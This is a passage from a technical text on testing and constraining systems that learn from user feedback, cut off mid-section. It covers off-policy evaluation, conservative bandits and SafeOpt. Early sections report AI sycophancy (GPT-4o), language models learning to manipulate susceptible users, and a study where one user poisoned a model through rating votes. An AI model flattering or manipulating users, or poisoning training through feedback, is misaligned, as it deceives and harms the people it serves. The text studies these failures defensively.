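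Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

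OpenAI retrained the model and reviewed it before release, which is the second of the four update arrangements, so this case shows that human review does not by itself catch a bad reward. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are similar to the signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on the test. The expert testers' judgement was more independent of that signal, and it was the only check that hinted at the problem.

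The account is limited as evidence because it comes from the company responsible. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the account how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

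Training on user approval can also teach a system to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the minority of users who rewarded manipulation, while behaving well with the rest. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings and backfired in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often such manipulation happens in real products.

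A system can get more approval by flattering only the users who prefer flattery than by treating everyone the same. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 950 approve of honest answers 70% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. The other 50 approve of honest answers 40% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time. If each user gets one answer, honesty for everyone receives an average of 685 approvals, flattery for everyone receives 615, and flattery for only the 50 receives 710. A reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none from the flattered group.

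Developers can reduce the risk by judging the policy on something they did not train it to improve. A health app could check pharmacy refills, ask people a month later whether the advice helped, or have clinicians read conversations with people who seem distressed or dependent. These checks are slower and more expensive than a rating button. Fewer people answer a follow-up question, and those who do may not be representative. But a small amount of independent evidence is probably more useful here than another million ratings.

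### False and hostile feedback

In the cases so far, users responded sincerely, but some users will not. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day after people got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Health studies face a less dramatic version of the problem when people enrol under false pretences. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff in the MiWaves trial removed fraudulent participants on its first day.

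*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) proves that an attacker who can alter the rewards can make common bandit algorithms choose a target action almost all the time. The total amount of alteration needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million roughly doubles it. The attacker makes the other actions look bad, so the algorithm tries them less and less often, which leaves fewer rewards to alter.

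An ordinary user has less power than that attacker, who sees each reward and can change it before the algorithm learns from it. Still, the result matters for safety because the system's log looks normal after the attack, with the algorithm favouring one action and the recorded rewards supporting that choice. Steady exploration makes the attack harder to sustain because the attacker has to keep falsifying the rewards of every other action for as long as the system runs.

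Attackers can also manipulate language models through rating buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could change what a model told other people after developers trained it on those votes. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the developer's computers if the product turns ratings into training data without further checks.

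### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit how much each user can contribute. Suppose 1,000 genuine users each give one rating a week, and 20 hostile accounts each give 50. Half of the week's 2,000 ratings are false. If the system counts at most one rating per account per week, the hostile share falls to 20 out of 1,020, or about 2%. However, the limit also discards real information from frequent users, who in a health service may be the sickest, and it fails if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

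Checks on where feedback comes from make it harder to submit feedback through extra accounts. The software can check that the person giving feedback is enrolled, that the system took the action they are rating, and that the reading came from a registered device. These checks do little to stop a genuine user from giving false feedback. They can also wrongly exclude people who share a phone or replace a sensor, and they require the developer to hold more personal data.

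Robust statistics reduce the influence of extreme values. A *trimmed mean*, for example, discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Such methods can be dangerous in a safety setting because a rare harm also looks like an extreme value. If 98 patients rate a new dose schedule 4 out of 5, and two who fainted rate it 0, trimming 5% from each end removes both zeros and gives an average of exactly 4. A developer who trims the data used for learning should have a person read every report of serious harm.

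Developers can also require more evidence before they act on a report. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a guardrail, a filter that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The software turns users' reports of the filter's mistakes into general rules, such as one that allows the sharing of public information. It then counts how often later reports support or contradict each rule. To estimate a rule's reliability, it uses a value from the low end of the plausible range instead of the simple success rate.

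A rule with one supporting report and none against has the same 100% success rate as a rule with ten supporting reports and none against. Suppose each rule is instead scored by a cautious value that its true reliability has a 90% chance of exceeding. The first rule then scores about 0.32 and the second about 0.81, so only the second takes effect at a threshold of 0.8. The developer can also set separate thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them, requiring stronger evidence before feedback makes the filter more permissive.

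Kim and colleagues report that the method stayed robust on simulated streams of reports when 20% of the users' labels were wrong. Wrong labels of this kind are closer to honest mistakes than to a coordinated campaign. The formula counts each report as separate evidence, so one person with ten accounts could still push a rule over the threshold. The method therefore needs a per-user limit and an identity check. With a high threshold, a correct report from a small group may also take a long time to gain enough support.

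Finally, a developer can delay training on new feedback. A week's delay gives staff time to notice a burst of new accounts or a sudden change in ratings, and to remove the bad data before any user encounters a policy trained on it. But if the current policy is harming people, the harm continues for that week.

The service should handle reports of harm separately from ratings, and faster. It could suspend a reminder as soon as it receives a credible report that the reminder led someone to take a double dose. Feedback that would expand what the system does would still wait for the full set of checks. Hostile users could file false reports to switch off useful reminders, so the service needs a safe substitute ready and somebody available to investigate quickly.

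## Testing a new policy on logged data before users meet it

Once developers have a reward they trust, they can use the old policy's logged decisions to estimate how a new policy would have performed. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. It relies on the old policy having made some choices at random, but the decisions in medical records are rarely random.

### Inverse propensity scoring

"Propensity" is another word for the logged probability. The basic method keeps the decisions where the new policy would have taken the same action as the old one, and gives each reward more weight the less likely that action was:

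estimated reward per decision = (1 / N) × the sum of (match × reward / probability)

- *N* is the number of logged decisions, including those where the two policies disagree.
- *Match* is 1 if the new policy would have taken the logged action in that situation, and 0 if not. If the new policy also chooses at random, the analyst uses its probability of taking that action instead.
- *Reward* is the number the system recorded after the action.
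- *Probability* is the logged probability of the action under the old policy.

Suppose a clinic's app has logged 10,000 invitations to book a blood-pressure check. It chose wording B with probability 0.2, so 2,000 patients saw B, and 300 of them booked. The reward is 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise. To score a policy that always chooses B, the analyst divides each of the 300 rewards by 0.2, so each counts as five, then divides the total of 1,500 by 10,000 to get an estimate of 0.15.

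The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its error due to chance, is about 0.009. Each decision contributes 5 in 3% of cases and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation of a single contribution is about 0.85. Averaging over 10,000 decisions divides that by 100.

Dividing 300 by 2,000 also gives 0.15, but only because B's probability was the same for everyone. Suppose instead that the system sent B in 90% of 5,000 evening decisions and 10% of 5,000 morning ones, and that 10% of evening patients and 30% of morning patients book when sent B. The raw success rate for B is 12%, because most of the data on B come from evenings. Inverse propensity scoring gives 20%, which is the rate if everyone were sent B.

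The correction fails if the logged probabilities are wrong. If the software logs 0.5 instead of 0.2 in the first example, the estimate falls to 0.06, and the developer may reject a good policy. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (*A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, 2016) found in data from the MSN news site that overriding a tenth of the chosen actions without correcting their probabilities made the training estimate wrong by a factor of three. An analyst can catch the error in the clinic example by adding up 1/probability over every use of B and dividing by N. The result should be close to 1, but with the wrong probability it is 0.4.

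Rarely tried actions cause a different problem, which is that the estimate becomes less precise. If the app had chosen B only 1% of the time, it would have about 100 uses of B and 15 bookings, with each booking counting as 100. The estimate would still be 0.15, but its standard error would rise to about 0.039. The app would need about 20 times as many decisions to get back to the original precision.

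### How many policies can one log test?

The same 10,000 decisions can also score a policy that sends B only to people over 60, or any other rule based on the recorded information. However, the more policies an analyst scores, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. The multiworld testing bound allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all K policies have confidence intervals of width

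√( C / (εN) × log(K / δ) )

Here ε is the smallest probability the system gives to any action, and C is a small constant. The number of policies, K, appears only inside the logarithm. With δ at 5%, going from one policy to a billion raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 23.7, so keeping the intervals equally narrow takes about eight times as much data. With A/B tests, the data needed grows at least in proportion to K.

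Agarwal and colleagues claim in a footnote that, in "one realistic scenario", testing a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests, but they don't derive the figure. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so the 21 is probably that number rounded up. If so, it leaves out the extra data that exploration requires. When every action has a probability of only 10%, the formula requires ten times as much data as running a single policy. With the factor of eight, the total is roughly 80 times the data for one policy, if C is the same in both cases. This is still far less data than a billion separate tests would need, but a developer should not assume that 21 tests' worth will be enough.

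The bound also assumes that the logged probabilities are correct, that users and their responses do not change, and that one decision does not affect the next. K has to include every policy the search could have picked, even those nobody looked at. The intervals are for the average over all users, not for any particular group.

If the log includes the right observations, an analyst can also change the reward later, for example to estimate how often each policy would have led to a complaint or a fall. The log will still provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of the 2,000 patients who saw B came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

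### Doubly robust estimation

Inverse propensity scoring makes no use of a model that predicts rewards. *Doubly robust* estimation starts with the model's prediction for the new policy's action, then corrects it using the model's errors in the log:

estimate = the average of [predicted reward for the new policy's action + match × (actual reward − predicted reward) / probability]

Suppose a model predicts that 13% of patients will book after seeing B. That implies 260 bookings among the 2,000 who saw it, but there were 300. The 40 extra bookings, divided by 0.2 and averaged over 10,000 decisions, add 0.02, which brings the estimate to 0.15. If the software had wrongly logged the probability as 0.5, the correction would be only 0.008 and the estimate 0.138. That is too low, but much closer than the 0.06 that the same error produces without the model. If the logged probability is right but the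 model predicts 50%, the correction is −0.35 and the estimate is again 0.15.

Langford shows that the error in the estimate is at most the product of the two errors. In the example with both mistakes, the reward model is off by 0.02 and the relative error from the wrong probability is 0.6, so the estimate is off by 0.012. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the method is accurate if either the reward model or the model of the past policy is good. In the paper's experiments, the method had lower variance than earlier ones.

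A model helps less when individual responses are hard to predict. If B is tried 1% of the time, a model that correctly predicts B's average but not which patients will book lowers the standard error only from 0.039 to 0.036.

### Lower bounds and a rule for release

Suppose the clinic's existing wording, the baseline policy, gets 12% of patients to book. B's estimate of 0.15 is higher, but it could be too high by chance. The safer comparison uses a *lower confidence bound*, a value low enough that the true performance will exceed it with, say, 95% confidence. There are several ways to calculate one:

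| Method | Lower bound if the app tried B 20% of the time | If it tried B 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.136 | 0.086 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | 0.123 | −0.04 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.089 | −1.07 |

The normal approximation assumes that averages over many decisions follow a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't, but it uses only the range of values that one decision can contribute, which is 0 to 5 in the first column and 0 to 100 in the second. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses how much the data vary. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) bases its bounds on this inequality.

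If the app tried B 20% of the time, B beats the baseline under the first two methods but not the third. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic, so in practice people use normal approximations. That seems reasonable when the app has tried an action thousands of times. The approximation fits badly when a few heavily weighted decisions dominate the estimate, which is also when a mistake is most likely.

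Bounds get much worse when each decision affects later ones, as in full reinforcement learning. The analyst divides the new policy's probability by the old one's at every step, multiplies these ratios together, and weights the total reward by the product. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested this on a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. With 20 steps, the largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, although the average was 0.191. From 100,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the new policy's expected reward, which cannot fall below zero.

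Capping each weighted reward gave a bound of 0.154. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound stays valid, and it removes the enormous range that ruined the other bounds. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

In a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same three researchers turned lower bounds into a release rule:

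1. Set aside four-fifths of the data for testing.
2. Use the other fifth to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Calculate the candidate's lower bound on the test data, once.
4. Release the candidate if its bound is at least the baseline's performance. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found" and keep the existing policy.

The developer tests only one candidate because each extra test is another chance to pass a bad policy. Testing two candidates, each at a 5% error rate, can pass a bad policy up to 10% of the time. The risk also adds up over repeated releases. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's limit on the chance of at least one bad release to k times the error rate after k rounds. With one round a week at a 5% error rate, that limit reaches 100% after 20 weeks and no longer guarantees anything.

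In the experiments, the rule wrongly passed policies in fewer than 0.6% of cases. But a policy counts as "safe" here if its average reward is no worse than a chosen level, so a policy that hurts a minority of users can still pass.

The rule can also need a lot of data. In an advertising test with 20 linked decisions per visitor, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million visitor histories to show with 95% confidence that a new policy beat the old one, although it was about 12% better. The website behind the test has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a hospital that treats 5,000 suitable patients a year would need 400 years to collect that many histories.

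### Untried actions, long sequences and changing users

If the old policy never took an action, the log has no evidence about it. Inverse propensity scoring then counts zero reward wherever the new policy would take that action. If zero is the worst possible reward, this makes the estimate too low, which is a safe mistake. If a fall scores −50, the analyst must first rescale the rewards so that the worst outcome scores zero, or an untried action will look better than a known harmful one. A doubly robust estimate is riskier here because it uses the reward model's prediction for the untried action with no logged data to correct it.

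Few long sequences of logged decisions will match a new policy, even when the old policy explored well. Suppose an app like Oralytics sent each prompt with probability one half. The chance that all 14 decisions in a week match those of a fixed new policy is 1 in 16,384. A trial that followed 79 people for ten weeks would produce 790 person-weeks, and probably none would match. Scoring each decision separately avoids this problem, but the estimate misses fatigue and other effects that build up over time.

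The population can also change between logging and release. Suppose a new reminder policy succeeds 20% of the time with retired people and 8% with shift workers, while the baseline succeeds 14% of the time with both. If the log is 80% retired people and 20% shift workers, the new policy averages 17.6% and beats the baseline, but if only 40% of users after release are retired, its average drops to 12.8%, below the baseline. Reweighting the log to match the expected users would reveal this, as long as the system recorded people's working patterns.

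The response to the same action sometimes changes over time. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a news policy on one day's data, it earned 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy the next day, and 46% as many the day after. Medical treatments become outdated more slowly than news, but staff, equipment and treatment guidelines all change, and the confidence bounds do not account for any of these changes.

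### Hidden causes and the AI Clinician

Doctors do not choose treatments at random, and they do not log the probability of each choice. An analyst working from medical records has to estimate these probabilities from how often doctors gave each treatment to similar patients. The estimates go wrong if doctors acted on something missing from the records.

Inverse propensity scoring can favor the worse policy when the records omit something that influenced past decisions. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are severely ill. A drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8% among the mild cases and from 50% to 40% among the severe ones. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, so half of all patients get it, and the analyst estimates the probability of treatment at 0.5. Of the 500 treated patients, 168 die; of the 500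 untreated, 90 die. Inverse propensity scoring therefore estimates a death rate of 33.6% if every patient gets the drug and 18% if none does. The true rates are 24% and 30%, so withholding the drug would look far better but cause 60 more deaths per thousand patients. Data on more patients would make the estimates more precise without correcting this bias.

This problem is central to the dispute over the best-known learned treatment policy, presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski et al., 2018). Every four hours, the policy recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000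 from other American hospitals. The policy did better than the doctors in off-policy estimates, and death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. The researchers called for prospective testing before anyone relied on it.

The finding about matching doses is weaker than it sounds. Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had used sepsis records to show that random policies, and even a policy of giving no treatment, can produce the same pattern (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*). Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose often means the patient was severely ill.

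They also warned that an importance-weighted estimate may depend on very few patients. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 990 of 1,000 patients have zero weight and the other ten have equal weight, the effective sample size is 10. If one of those ten has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1, it is about 1.2, and the estimate depends mostly on one patient's outcome.

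Jeter and colleagues (2019) reviewed the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether some of the treatments made clinical sense. A policy with good average results can still recommend unsound treatments for some patients, and reviewing individual cases takes little effort.

Later work has not settled the question. Festor and colleagues (2022), who included some of the original researchers, defined four dangerous kinds of sepsis decision. In past records, the AI Clinician recommended three of the four less often than doctors had chosen them, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. The group then changed the reward to discourage such decisions and retrained the policy. These results are useful evidence about known hazards but little evidence about survival. Luo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that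 the ranking of learning methods depended heavily on the evaluation measure and on how the researchers set up the problem. In some cases, random policies scored better than learned ones.

Trials also provide indirect evidence about the AI Clinician, which on average recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Two large randomised trials have since compared restricted fluids with more generous use in patients with sepsis. In the European CLASSIC trial (2022), 42.3% of patients on restricted fluids died within 90 days, against 42.1% of those given more. In the American CLOVERS trial (2023), the figures were 14.0% and 14.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trials tested one broad strategy for everybody, so they don't refute a policy that adjusts doses to each patient, but they make it unlikely that giving all patients less fluid saves many lives.

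None of these studies measured what happens to patients when doctors follow the AI Clinician. Its offline results were a reason to study it further but only weak support for using it to treat patients.

### What simulators add

A simulator generates artificial users or patients who respond to the system's actions. It lets developers test actions the old policy never took and situations too rare to appear in the log. It can also run the cycle of learning and updating for many simulated months, whereas off-policy evaluation usually tests one fixed policy. For a system that updates weekly, this is the only way to see before launch where the updates might lead.

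Sometimes a log is detailed enough to show almost exactly how a new policy would have performed. Microsoft's Azure cloud service waited ten minutes before moving work off an unresponsive machine, so each record showed what would have happened after any shorter wait. Agarwal and colleagues used these records to estimate that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19%. After launch, the learned policy might move work immediately, and the new records would no longer show whether the machine would have recovered.

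Most simulators depend much more on a model. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses models to get confidence bounds where importance sampling needs too much data, as in robotics. The method fits many models to random resamples of the log, runs the new policy in each, and takes a result from the low end as the bound. This allows for chance variation in the data, but if the models all share a wrong assumption, their results will all be wrong in the same direction. A simulator fitted to the 1,000 patients above would show that the drug kills people, however many times an analyst resampled the data.

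Optimising a policy inside a simulator amplifies the effect of the simulator's errors, because the search favours policies that benefit from them. Suppose 100 policies all have a true success rate of 15%, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest-scoring policy will score about 20%. Developers should therefore test the chosen policy on data or in a simulator that they did not use to choose it.

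Developers can also run the old policy in the simulator and compare the results with real outcomes that the modellers did not use to build the simulator. A mismatch rules the simulator out, but a good match only shows that it works for actions similar to those the old policy took. For untried actions, developers can vary the assumptions they trust least, for example by making simulated patients tire of prompts twice as fast. They can then reject any policy that becomes dangerous in a plausible version of the simulator.

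### A release checklist

A developer can work through these steps before any user meets the new policy:

- Write down the baseline, the reward, the harms to measure and the pass mark before opening the test data.
- For each action, check that the sum of 1/probability over its uses, divided by the number of decisions, is close to 1.
- List the situations where the candidate would take an action that the log rarely or never contains. Make the candidate use the baseline action there, or collect more data.
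- Report the effective sample size, overall and for each group that could be hurt.
- Calculate the lower bound once, on data that played no part in choosing the candidate, and keep the old policy if the bound falls below the baseline.
- Calculate an upper bound on each serious harm, and treat "none observed" as a rate that could be as high as 3 divided by the number of uses.
- Repeat the estimate on the most recent data, and again with the log reweighted to match the expected users.
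- If nobody randomised the decisions, ask the people who made them what they knew that the records leave out. Do not release a consequential policy on such data alone.
- Run the candidate and its update procedure in a simulator under pessimistic assumptions.
- Have specialists read individual decisions, especially those that differ most from current practice.

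## Limiting what the system may try on users

A policy can pass every offline test and still hurt somebody, because logged data contain few examples of rare harms and a learning system keeps trying new actions. So developers also limit what the running system may do. The limits range from a list of forbidden actions to a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance.

### Forbidden actions, caps and probability bounds

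The simplest limit is a rule that removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Such a rule could stop a clinic's software from offering a drug that lowers blood pressure to a patient whose last reading was low, or stop a car's software from offering a lane change while another vehicle is alongside. Trella and colleagues note that trials restrict actions in this way, based on the participant's current state, when an action such as giving a drug may have side effects.

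If the software applies the rule correctly and its information is right, the forbidden action never happens. The main risk is wrong or missing information. A rule against giving a drug to people with kidney disease fails if the record omits the disease, so the rule should treat a missing test result as a reason to remove the drug from the options. Rules about single actions can also miss dangerous combinations, such as two drugs that are each safe alone. Several rules together may remove every option, so the developer needs one action that is always available, such as asking a nurse.

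Filtering changes the probabilities that the software must log. Suppose the policy gives three messages probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rule removes the first. The probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If the software logs the original 0.3 for the second message, off-policy evaluation will give each of that message's successes twice its proper weight.

A cap limits how often the system may act. Oralytics had an upper and a lower threshold for the number of prompts, because too many can drive people away and too few deprive them of the help they signed up for. Staff checked the counts every day and contacted the software engineers if a participant's count fell outside the range. A cap enforced in software guarantees only that the count stays within the limit. Ten prompts a week may be harmless for most people but too many for someone who already gets reminders from three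 other apps.

The third simple limit keeps each action's probability within a range. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* describes design simulations for Oralytics that kept the probability of a prompt between 0.1 and 0.9. The trial's final algorithm turned estimates into probabilities with a smooth curve that levels off before it reaches 0 or 1.

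The Oralytics team had two reasons for this, the first of which was statistical. The trial mainly tested whether a prompt improves the next brushing session, which requires many decisions with a prompt and many without. Over about 11,000 decisions, a system that prompted with probability 0.99 each time would leave only about 110 decisions without a prompt, compared with about 1,100 at a probability of 0.9.

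The second reason was to keep the system learning, because it would get no more evidence about prompts if the probability of sending one were zero. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes a physical-activity app, gives the same two reasons for its bounds. It sets separate minimum probabilities for sending a suggestion and for sending nothing, so a developer could set a lower minimum for the riskier action. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), a design for a future deployment, also uses bounds. Its software fits many versions of its model, uses the share that favour a suggestion as the probability of sending one, and then applies the bounds.

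Probability bounds protect the data more than they protect the user. With a minimum of 0.1 and 140 decisions, a participant will receive about 14 prompts on average, even if the system is almost certain that prompts annoy them. That is tolerable for toothbrushing messages, but if a drug seems to be harming the patient, the filter has to remove that action altogether, and the minimum should apply only to the actions that remain. An upper bound on the probability also doesn't replace a cap on the number of prompts. If the system sends a prompt with probability 0.9 at each of 14 decisions in a week, there is a 23% chance that it sends all 14.

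### Conservative bandits

A *conservative bandit* lets the system experiment only while its total performance stays close to the baseline's, whereas caps and bounds don't depend on how well the actions work. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

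The algorithm keeps a budget:

budget = expected reward so far − (1 − permitted loss) × what the baseline would have earned

Before each decision, the system finds the action with the highest plausible reward. It then calculates what the budget would be if every new action, including this one, performed only as well as its lower confidence bound. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the system takes the new action. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which builds the budget up again.

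Suppose a clinic's standard reminder succeeds 60% of the time and the clinic permits a loss of 10%. The system must then average at least 54%. Each use of the standard reminder adds 0.06 to the budget, the difference between 0.60 and 0.54. A completely untested reminder might never succeed, so trying it costs 0.54, and the system has to make nine baseline decisions to pay for one test. As evidence about the new reminder improves, the price falls:

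| Lowest plausible success rate of the new reminder | Cost of one test | Baseline decisions needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54 | 9 |
| 18% | 0.36 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 4 |
| 42% | 0.12 | 2 |
| 54% or more | None | 0 |

The algorithm also re-evaluates past tests using the latest lower bound, which frees part of the budget for further tests. But the lower bound rises slowly, because the confidence intervals have to hold throughout a long run. If a new reminder succeeds in 70% of its tests, its lower bound at 95% confidence reaches 54% after about 360 tests under the tighter of the paper's two formulas, and after about 2,000 under the simpler one.

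Wu and colleagues prove that with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the expected total never falls below the permitted level during the run. The proof assumes that each action's average reward stays constant. The system can start without knowing the baseline's success rate, but it must then be more cautious while learning that rate. The paper's tests were simulations with one baseline and four alternatives, in which the conservative algorithm eventually did almost as well as an unrestricted one.

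*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to systems that choose according to each user's situation. Its algorithm takes a new action only if it would stay within the budget under the most pessimistic version of its model that fits the data. The total reward lost to caution stops growing after a while, so it matters little in a long deployment. The guarantee assumes that reward is a linear function of the recorded features. If a message helps people with mild symptoms and harms people with severe ones, but the model has no term for severity, the actual harm may exceed the calculated worst case.

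The more serious limitation is that the budget restricts only the total loss across all users, so a small group can bear all of it. Suppose the clinic makes one decision for each of 1,000 patients. It gives the standard reminder to 900 of them, of whom 540 succeed, and a new one to the other 100, of whom none do. The total of 540 is exactly 90% of the 600 successes the standard reminder would have produced if everyone had received it, so the system has stayed within its budget. Yet about 60 of the 100 patients who got the new reminder would have succeeded with the standard one.

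Unused budget also carries over. After 900 baseline decisions, the system can run 100 worthless tests in a row, and it could run all of them on patients who arrive on the same night. Finding a better reminder lets the system experiment even more. If a reminder works 80% of the time, each use adds 0.26 to the budget, so roughly two uses on some patients allow one worthless test on another.

A developer can keep a separate budget for each group or each person. With 140 decisions per person and a permitted loss of 10%, nobody would receive more than 14 worthless actions. This works for reminders, because a person who misses out today can benefit later, but later benefits do not compensate someone for a serious fall.

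*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) presents a stricter version, which applies the limit to the rewards the system actually received instead of the expected ones. The system therefore can't meet the limit in expectation while real patients do badly by chance, but the limit still applies to the total rather than to each patient.

The rule becomes harder to apply when one decision affects the next. In a bandit, returning to the baseline always adds to the expected budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in full reinforcement learning, the budget may not grow immediately. If an experimental dose has left a patient unwell, the standard dose may do badly for several days and add nothing to the budget while the patient recovers.

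### SafeOpt and spinal cord stimulation

A conservative bandit allows bad results if good ones offset them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which instead requires every trial to stay above a safety threshold. SafeOpt suits settings that vary by degree, such as the strength of an electrical pulse, where similar settings should produce similar responses.

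The algorithm starts from at least one setting that people already know is safe. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a *Gaussian process* to the results so far. This statistical model gives an estimate and a plausible range for every setting, including untried ones.
2. Extend the safe set. Start from the lower end of the range at a setting already in the set, and subtract the largest drop that could occur on the way to a new setting. If the result is still above the threshold, the new setting is safe.
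3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those whose results might show that more settings are safe.
4. Try the most uncertain of these, and record the response.

Suppose a muscle response below 40 points is unacceptable, and the response can change by at most 20 points per volt. At 3.0 volts the lower end of the range is 50. The response can fall by 10 points before it reaches the threshold, so every setting from 2.5 to 3.5 volts is safe. The system tries 3.5 volts and finds that the lower end there is 48, which extends the safe set to 3.9 volts.

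Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can reach safely. It may miss the best setting overall. If 6 volts would work best but everything between 4 and 5 volts is painful, the algorithm will stay below 4 volts.

The guarantee holds only if the response changes no faster than the algorithm assumes. If the response actually falls by 40 points per volt beyond 3.5 volts, it could be 32 at 3.9 volts, below the threshold, even though the algorithm has classed that setting as safe. Developers rarely know the steepest possible drop for a new patient. They can use a pessimistic figure, but the safe set then grows more slowly. The response must also stay the same over time, and the sensor must measure the relevant harm. For example, a threshold on muscle response will not detect a skin burn under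 the electrode.

The 2015 paper presents spinal cord therapy for patients as an application, but its data came from rats with spinal injuries. Sui and colleagues fitted a model to 351 stimulations using 126 electrode configurations, then compared algorithms on that model. An ordinary bandit algorithm soon chose configurations below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set safely. In a second test, on film ratings, SafeOpt occasionally recommended a film below the threshold. Such errors are possible because SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability, and real ratings may not fit the model's assumptions.

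Three years later, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) tested a successor called StageOpt on a person. StageOpt first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting, and it can use separate measures for safety and benefit. The researchers used it to help a tetraplegic patient recover the ability to grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose which patterns to use on a 32-channel electrode, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. They report that it never chose an unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, its choices worked better than the physician's best one.

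This result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient, with no comparison group. The method assumes that the patient's response does not change, but people in rehabilitation may improve with practice, which could account for some of the gain. If the trials were independent, finding no unsafe patterns in 564 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about one unsafe pattern in 190 trials.

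SafeOpt also struggles when there are many settings to adjust. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested it on an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions, where it could not expand beyond its starting points. Their alternative, HdSafeBO, searches near the best safe setting found so far and accepts a weaker guarantee, that each trial is safe with at least a chosen probability. It can judge safety by the optimistic end of its estimated range only if that probability is below 50%, and must otherwise use the cautious end. Wei and colleagues report success in experiments that used nerve stimulation to control human movement, but a guarantee below 50% would be useless to a patient if an unsafe trial could cause injury.

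### Constrained learning

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate. *Constrained reinforcement learning* covers cases in which actions also change what happens later. The developer gives the system a reward and a separate cost for harm, and asks for the policy with

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ a fixed limit

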